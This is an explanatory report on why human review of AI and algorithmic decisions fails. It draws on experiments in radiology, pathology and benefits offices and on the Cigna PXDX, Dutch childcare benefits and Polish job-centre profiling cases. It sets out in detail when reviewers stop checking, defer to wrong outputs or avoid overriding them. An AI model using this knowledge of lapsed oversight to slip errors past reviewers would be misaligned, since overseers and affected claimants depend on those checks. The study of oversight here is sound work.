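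The effect can be very large when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

More time does not necessarily help. Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was giving them bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also led to more false alarms. But *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct if given the chance. Perhaps people look again when they can take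 back an answer, but not when they are only slowed down.

The effect does not appear in every experiment. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss a lesion when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy. All these experiments also involve spotting something in an image. Comparing a draft decision with a file is slower and more deliberate, so the effect could be smaller there.

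In the benefits office, a reviewer who checks 30 drafts a day sees one or two that contain errors. If the developer cut the error rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the same reviewer would see about one every seven working days and might well stop expecting them. The office could then no longer count on its reviewers to catch the remaining errors. Claimants would still be better off, because even with no review, the office would send out only 1.5 errors a day, compared with 12.6 now.

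### The cost of verifying compared with accepting

Even an alert reviewer has to decide when to stop checking. In Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer stops when the likely benefit of another minute of checking no longer justifies the time. That point depends on how often the reviewer thinks the system errs, how long errors take to find, and how much harm they do if missed.

In the model, when the system improves, reviewers who know its true error rate check less, so the work gets faster but the share of outputs that go out wrong stays the same. Improving the system lowers that share only once the system is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. Until then, the deployer could lower it by making errors quicker to find, for example by linking each figure in a draft to its source. The result that the share stays exactly the same depends on the model's search formula and on reviewers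 reading the whole draft rather than stopping at the first error.

Reviewers who trust the system too much look more productive. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, and a reviewer thinks the system errs a tenth as often as it does. If errors are common enough, the reviewer finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but the extra errors cause a net loss of 33.5 minutes per task. The reviewer's manager sees the time saved but not the loss, which may fall on somebody else.

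Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers checking AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Because the reviewer was a single AI system with the costs spelled out in its prompt, the result supports the model's logic but is not direct evidence about people.

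*Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer working through a queue, where each extra minute spent on one output delays all the outputs behind it. As the queue grows, each check delays more work, so the reviewer checks only the outputs that look riskiest. Hiring fewer reviewers therefore lengthens the wait and also changes which outputs get checked.

People's accounts of their own habits fit these models fairly well. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI produced its output. They skipped some checks deliberately, but at other times they stopped paying attention without noticing at the time. An agent that keeps asking for approval gives people many more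 occasions to do either.

### Experiments with deadlines and heavier workloads

Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. In one of the most relevant, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to do a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first by themselves and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in front of them. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

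In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, an expert's original answer was on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold, but the expert then followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. Nineteen of these cases occurred under the time pressure of a countdown and 19 without it. The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often experts accepted wrong advice.

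Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. When wrong advice misled them, their answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though this comparison rests on only 19 cases in each condition. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate. Even with the countdown, their average error using the AI was 12.2 points, compared with 13.6 when they worked alone with no time limit.

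So a reviewer in a hurry can still do better with AI than a reviewer with plenty of time can do without it. This supports using the AI but does not show that the reviewer catches its mistakes. The countdown is also an imperfect stand-in for a busy laboratory. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in their first report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, that pathologists normally feel time pressure from the volume of specimens waiting, not from a clock on each one. A ten-second limit also matters less for a quick visual estimate than it would for reading a case file.

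Time pressure lowers accuracy more on harder questions. *The PERFORM Study* tested residents in obstetrics and gynaecology on clinical scenarios, and their accuracy fell from 73.2 percent without a time limit to 49.6 percent with one. The AI models' accuracy fell from 76.9 to 67.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. The residents were answering the questions themselves rather than checking an AI's answers, but a doctor who can't work out the answer in time will also find it hard to spot an AI's mistake.

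Patent offices provide evidence from real work over a longer period. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research that found that when examiners are promoted and given fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Promotion presumably doesn't make examiners less skilled, so the lost hours are the likelier cause. Approving is easier than rejecting in patent examination, as it often is when reviewing AI outputs.

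The results at one software company were more reassuring. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers and found that the company had nearly reached its target after ten months. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without comment. Yet engineers did not reverse or repair changes more often than before.

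The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, or the human comments may not have been preventing many faults. Some problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, might also take longer to appear. Mistakes in software are easier to notice than mistakes in benefits decisions, because faulty code often fails a test or prompts a user to complain, while a claimant who is wrongly refused may assume the refusal was right.

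### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Reviewers may approve an algorithm's decisions without checking them when skipping the check saves their employer money. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) draws on internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe PXDX, a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. An algorithm compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis, and flags those that do not match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

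Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

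Nobody opened the files because reviewing them would have cost too much. Former executives told ProPublica, the news organisation that published the investigation, that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor review the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on the list typically cost about the same, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay the claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that this would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A full review would have cost more than that. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and was "not efficient".

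Cigna also expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

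Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, and its figures do not show how many denials were wrong. Muney maintained that the system picked out claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

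PXDX matches claims against a list and is much simpler than a modern AI system. According to the former employees, Cigna never expected the reviewers to check the files, so they had little opportunity to become complacent. The case is therefore of little use for studying human attention, but it is strong evidence that a deployer can build a process around a check that takes almost no time.

The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that PXDX breached the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In September 2026, Cigna announced a $3 billion productivity programme that includes the use of AI. Executives told investors that they would automate and modernise processes, manage suppliers better and make employees more efficient (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative,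 including use of AI*).

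## What happens to checking when reviewers lack expertise

Cigna's reviewers were doctors with the training to judge the claims they signed, but they lacked the time. A reviewer can also have enough time but lack the expertise to tell a right output from a wrong one.

### Knowing the subject, the system and the case

An overseer needs to know the subject, such as the rules of a benefit or the signs of a disease. They also need to know how the AI system tends to fail and the facts of the case, including any the system was not given.

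Suppose an AI system drafts a letter refusing a benefit because the claimant earned £1,800 last month and the limit is £1,500. In fact she earns £900 every four weeks, and two paydays fell in the same month. Under the rules, only one of them counts. An experienced caseworker knows that rule, but the draft gives only a monthly total, which looks ordinary. An engineer who works on the system may know that it adds up every payment in a calendar month, but not that this breaks the rules. The claimant knows when she gets paid, but not the rule or how the system calculated her income.

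The caseworker could catch the error by opening the payslips. But unless someone has told her how the system adds up income, she has no more reason to open them for this claim than for any other.

Deployers usually hire reviewers for their knowledge of the subject. Reviewers can't easily learn on the job how the system fails, because they find out only about the errors that somebody catches. They may not learn much even from those, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

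### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The simplest way to study expertise is to compare novices with experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

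| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its reviewers only on correct outputs would see almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the novices, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These radiologists averaged over 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the research.

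There were only five of them, so the 45.5 percent is a rough estimate. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares right advice with wrong advice and does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A wrong BI-RADS category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

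In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, more experienced readers were less influenced by an AI system's false findings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without the AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so the differences between groups could reflect the particular people involved.

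Inexperienced doctors also have the most to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved the most when they used AI. It concludes that correct alerts help inexperienced readers the most, but wrong ones can also harm them the most. Clinics without specialists therefore have the strongest reason to use such a system but are the least able to oversee it.

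### A heart-sound classifier that got steadily worse

An AI system that has worked well for months can start to fail, for instance because of a technical fault or a change in the patients it is used on. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

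The system's advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another sign that something was seriously wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first ten recordings to 58 percent in the last ten. The AI was wrong about every one of the last ten, and participants still accepted its advice 42 percent of the time, even though it had already done no better than chance on ten earlier recordings.

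Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This didn't help people catch errors, although the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, this group got 52 percent right, about the same as guessing, while those who saw the AI's advice first got 65 percent.

The judge-first group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. In the last three blocks, these unassisted answers were more accurate than those participants gave with the AI's help. So a lack of subject knowledge can't explain why people who had classified a sound correctly often gave up the right answer when the AI disagreed.

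Participants' confidence in their own first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96 percent accurate system doubted themselves rather than the system. When asked about the experiment afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

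The participants also did worse than the AI when it was working well. In the first block, its advice was 90 percent accurate, but their answers were only 81 percent accurate because they overruled some correct advice and followed some incorrect advice.

Experience did not affect the results, but this was a weak test because only 11 participants were experienced physicians. Participants were also told only the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the recording came from, whereas a doctor on a ward could examine the patient. Few real systems would fall from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, although a slower decline might be even harder to spot.

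Order did matter in another study, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, where both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. One negative result doesn't rule out the benefits of judging first, but it shows that a deployer can't assume them.

### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

A deployer could try to give reviewers the missing knowledge through training, which is also the idea behind the AI-literacy duty in the EU's AI Act. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

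NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a study in which doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to consult the AI.

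Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the entire loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points per case. The researchers planted the errors, so the result doesn't depend on how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made its own mistakes.

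Doctors in the trial were still vulnerable to the AI's errors after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The doctors had learned that language models can be wrong, but to find out which of the six recommendations were wrong, they had to work through each case themselves. A doctor who does that saves little time by using the AI.

### Evidence that anyone can read

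*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) found that the deference to AI seen in these medical experiments does not extend to every setting. It reports three Dutch experiments, two with members of the public and one with civil servants.

Participants acted as board members of a school that could keep only two of three new teachers. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher from human resources and a score out of ten predicting her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to rely on. All were told that the scores were 95 percent accurate. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had.

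In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied the lowest-scoring teacher's name, which was either typically Dutch or El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed her.

| Experiment | Score from algorithm | Score from human experts | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
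| 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

*The comparisons by name include only participants of Dutch descent.*

In the first two experiments, only about one in nine participants followed the score, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. Around 80 percent dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias.

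One set of studies tested whether people follow an algorithm more than they would follow a human expert, while the medical experiments tested whether wrong advice makes people less accurate. Both sets of results can be right, because a radiologist misled by an AI's suggestion might have been just as misled by a colleague's.

The tasks also required different amounts of expertise. The written evaluation was in plain language next to the score, so any participant could see that the two conflicted. To notice that the AI's advice about a heart sound was wrong, a participant might have to hear a faint murmur, which takes training. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. Lack of expertise may therefore impair checking most when the evidence of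 an error is hard to interpret.

Another explanation from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc is that their participants had little experience of AI, whereas pilots and doctors have used reliable automation for years and learned to trust it. If so, officials could defer more to AI as they get used to reliable systems.

### Selective adherence

People may also follow automated advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes. This is called selective adherence. In the second Dutch experiment, 12.3 percent of participants followed a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, compared with 8.6 percent otherwise.

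The evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, although the researchers had committed to its direction in advance. Most of the difference also came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. In that group, 12.9 percent followed the score for the teacher with the Moroccan name and 6.2 percent for the teacher with the Dutch name. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. The experiment was too small to establish that the two groups really differed, but it provides little support for selective adherence to algorithms in particular.

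Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study by Stevenson of court records from Kentucky, where judges had to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. They had the same legal expertise whatever the defendant's race, so expertise does not guarantee that a reviewer will correct errors evenly.

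### Unexplained flags in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learning algorithm to pick out high-risk applications, with nationality as one of its criteria. Employees then checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask the applicants for more information. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the employees received no information about why the system had given an application a high risk score.

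These officials knew the rules and could find out the facts of a case, but they did not know how the system worked. If they had known that an applicant's nationality had raised the score, they could have given the flag less weight. An unexplained flag gave them a reason to be suspicious but nothing specific to check. DWP's benefits officers don't see the reasons for a flag either, though they have no score to defer to.

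The tax authority wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Explaining the flags might not have prevented this. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. An official who already associated foreign nationality with fraud might have accepted nationality as a good reason for a flag. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal illustrates selective adherence, though it can't show how the same officials would have treated identical flags on families with only Dutch nationality.

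The third experiment took place in February 2021, a few weeks after the government fell, and the pattern reversed. Civil servants were less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm than when it came from human experts. They were also less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm and the human experts at rates that did not differ significantly.

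Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, though some may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially as the panel that surveyed them had links to the government. If the first explanation is right, the officials learned from the publicity about one way such systems fail. The experiment can't show how long they remembered this.

### Overseers who knew that the AI discriminated

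*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which people knew about the system's main flaw. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

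Some of the professionals decided without AI. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI.

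The AI still influenced them. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men instead and discriminated against Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But the results show that people can reject much of a system's advice and still make more discriminatory decisions because of it.

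The professionals learned from the warning that the AI was biased, but not which of their 12 choices to change, and this kind of bias rarely shows in a single choice. In later interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases.

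### Whether people and AI do better together

The results of these experiments conflict, partly because the tasks differ so much. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measurements from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did not outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

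In the heart-sound experiment, for example, participants lowered the AI's accuracy when it was better than they were, and the AI lowered theirs when it was worse. To do better than either alone, a reviewer has to know when to trust the AI, which requires understanding both the system and the subject.

Adding a reviewer can still be useful despite the average result, because a person and an AI together can do better than the weaker of the two, and a deployer may not know in advance which one that is. The experiments also predate today's models, and many gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the same research and found that most of it overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better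 results. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with better joint performance when people also got feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't.

The studies in that reanalysis also differed in other ways, so it can't prove that feedback was the cause. But its result is consistent with the interviews in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, and it suggests that reviewers in a benefits office would be more effective if the office told them which of their decisions were later overturned.

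Expert reviewers hired to fill the gap may catch more of the AI's errors but also overrule more of its correct outputs. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A deployer that counts only the errors caught will miss the correct outputs that reviewers overruled.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also lose expertise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations that doctors in Poland did without AI, before and after their clinics began using it for other examinations. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma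 fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and the patients before and after were different people. Something else at the clinics could also have changed, such as the doctors' workload or which patients they examined without AI. The study also can't show whether the doctors would regain their skill after a few weeks of working without the system.

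Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the opposite for beginners. Doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, but an AI system that points out growths could plausibly help a novice learn what they look like. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, states that evidence is scarce on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skills over time.

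Doctors may lose confidence before they lose skill. In the heart-sound experiment, participants became less sure of their first answers within 40 recordings, although those answers stayed about as accurate. A doctor who no longer trusts their own judgment is less likely to overrule an AI, even if that judgment is still good.

If AI does erode skill, the supply of expert overseers will shrink. Most of today's experts learned by doing the work, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment had over 15 years of practice. When AI takes over the routine cases, these experts get less practice, and their successors may never get enough to replace them when they retire. A deployer may not notice the loss while the system works well, because inexperienced radiologists with correct suggestions were nearly as accurate as experienced ones. It would discover the loss when the system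 started to fail and its reviewers could no longer recognise the errors.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring doctors to make their own assessment first may help preserve their skills, though it did not make them better at catching errors. It would also take more of their time.

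## Whether reviewers have the authority and incentive to overrule the system

A doctor who independently reaches a different conclusion from the AI still has to decide whether to act on it. Noticing an error protects nobody if the reviewer can't change the output or has too strong an incentive not to.

### Permission and practical authority

Most definitions of human oversight mention authority. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as work done by someone with the competence and authority to change an algorithm's output. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report on AI in US public benefits by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, calls for "actual power to intercede". European data protection regulators require oversight to be more than a "token gesture", in guidance quoted in the Dutch data protection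 authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

A deployer can give reviewers formal permission to overrule the system by writing in a manual that staff have the final say, and the developer can add an override button. Practical authority is harder to provide. A reviewer has it if, on an ordinary working day, they can change an output they have good reason to think is wrong, expect the change to stand, and not suffer for it.

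### What raises the price of disagreement

In some systems, reviewers must give a written reason when they override an output but not when they accept it. Overrides can be biased, as those of the Kentucky judges seem to have been, and written reasons give an auditor something to check. But reviewers can also accept a wrong output out of prejudice, and this rule leaves no record of their reasons.

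Targets for the number of cases closed further discourage reviewers from overriding the system. Some employers even set a target for how often reviewers agree with it.

Reviewers also risk more blame for mistakenly overriding the system than for mistakenly following it, because they can blame the system only if they followed it.

Overriding the system is also discouraging when reviewers have nobody to report its faults to. If the same fault affects 40 files a month and each override takes 15 minutes, the reviewer spends ten hours a month correcting something the developer could fix once. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found this kind of burden during two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency, where caseworkers had to do extra "repair work" when algorithms disrupted their decisions but got no extra time for it.

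### A reviewer who spots a likely error

Suppose a benefits reviewer thinks a draft refusal is 70 percent likely to be wrong. Accepting it takes one click, while overriding it takes 15 minutes of writing. If a manager later discovers that the reviewer's choice was wrong, dealing with the consequences takes 120 minutes. Because the system logs every override, managers discover half of the mistaken ones, but only 5 percent of mistaken acceptances.

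| Expected cost to the reviewer | Accept | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reasons | 0 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Being found wrong | 70% × 5% × 120 = 4.2 minutes | 30% × 50% × 120 = 18 minutes |
| Total | 4.2 minutes | 33 minutes |

So the reviewer loses far less time by accepting a refusal that is probably wrong than by overriding it. Even a reviewer who was certain of the error would expect to lose six minutes by accepting the draft and 15 by overriding it. The claimant might lose weeks of income, but the reviewer bears none of that loss.

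If the deployer asked for the same note whether the reviewer accepted or overrode the system's output, and audited both equally often, the reviewer would do better to override whenever an error was more likely than not. The notes would use some review capacity, so they would have to be very short.

Real reviewers also care about claimants, and many would give up half an hour to prevent a wrongful refusal, though they may be less willing to do so for the tenth file of the day.

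### Poland's three profiles

In a well-documented case, staff at Polish job centres had permission to override an algorithm but seldom did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the algorithm worked. The software answered eight of 24 questions, such as the person's age and education, from the job centre's records. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and chose each answer from a fixed list. Each answer had a score, and the software used the scores to place the person in one of three profiles according to their supposed "employment potential".

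Kuba and Staszewska explain in *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* (2022) that the profile determined what help people could apply for. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, gives the share of unemployed people in each profile.

| Profile | Supposed employment potential | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2% | Job placement, and other help in justified cases |
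| II | Average | 65% | The full range |
| III | Lowest | 33% | No regular programmes, and little else in practice |

Someone wrongly placed in profile III could therefore miss out on training or a subsidised job. Unemployed people had no separate right to appeal against their profile, and some did not know they had been profiled. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire, so unemployed people could not see which answers their counsellor had ticked. This left the counsellor as almost the only person who could notice a mistake.

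Counsellors could change the profile at the end of the interview if they typed in a justification. In its handbook, the ministry told them they could do this when a person's attitude did not match their answers. The ministry thus presented the override as a way to catch dishonest applicants rather than to correct a faulty algorithm.

### Why counsellors rarely changed the profile

According to ministry figures from 2015, counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases. Many knew how to change one, since 49.3 percent of counsellors had done so at least once. The average counsellor had 234 unemployed people in 2014, so a rate of 0.58 percent would mean one or two changed profiles per caseload. The share of profiles changed was higher in later figures but still below 4 percent.

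The system's accuracy may explain part of the low override rate, but probably not all of it, because the counsellors were critical of the algorithm. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a later study based on interviews, documents and statistics, found that the policy and the organisation of the job centres both contributed to the counsellors' reluctance to overrule it.

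Counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it. The justification took time and exposed them to scrutiny. When a counsellor went to change a profile, the software displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded all such changes. The ministry could see the changes.

The counsellors were also in a hurry. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. The following year, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. If a counsellor needed five minutes to write the justification for changing a profile, they could have interviewed another person in that time.

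Counsellors had reasons to leave people in profile III. In one job centre, they met people in profile II as often as once a week and some people in profile III only twice a year. One counsellor told researchers it was "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of people in profile III, because it left her time for people she could help. Job centres with better results also received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses, and people in profile III seemed the least likely to improve the results. So even where managers did not discourage overrides, moving someone from III to II could mean more work for the counsellor and a worse record for the office.

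### Disagreement that the software did not record

Some counsellors got round the algorithm without using the override. One question was about what made it hard for the person to take up work, and none of its 22 possible answers was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was that employers wanted an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the scores. HIIG reports that some staff instead adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

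If a counsellor changes a person's answer to get a different result, that would be recorded in the ministry's statistics as accepting the algorithm's result, so the override rate understates how often counsellors disagreed with it. These workarounds help counsellors cope, but they are a poor substitute for oversight. The counsellor leaves no explanation that anyone could review, and the change may help the person or shut them out. None of the workarounds counsellors described would have added the missing answer to the list, so the next counsellor to interview a homeless person would have the same problem.

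Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in June 2018, and parliament repealed the profiling rules in April 2019. The Tribunal held that the rules for collecting people's data belonged in a statute rather than a ministerial regulation. Its decision was not based on the failure of human oversight, and it did not require a separate right of appeal. Kuba and Staszewska point out that because the grounds were formal, a future government could bring profiling back.

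### Four kinds of circumstance that affect oversight

Research on why people rely too much on automated systems has concentrated on the limits of human thinking. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025, *Journal of European Social Policy*) argues that this research has neglected the setting in which people work. The article uses the Polish case to identify policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shape frontline oversight.

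The evidence above includes examples of each. The ministry's policy gave counsellors the final decision, but the ministry then monitored those who used that authority. The caseloads and bonuses were organisational factors. Professional factors include how staff understand their own responsibility. According to HIIG, many treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The technology made accepting a profile easier than changing it.

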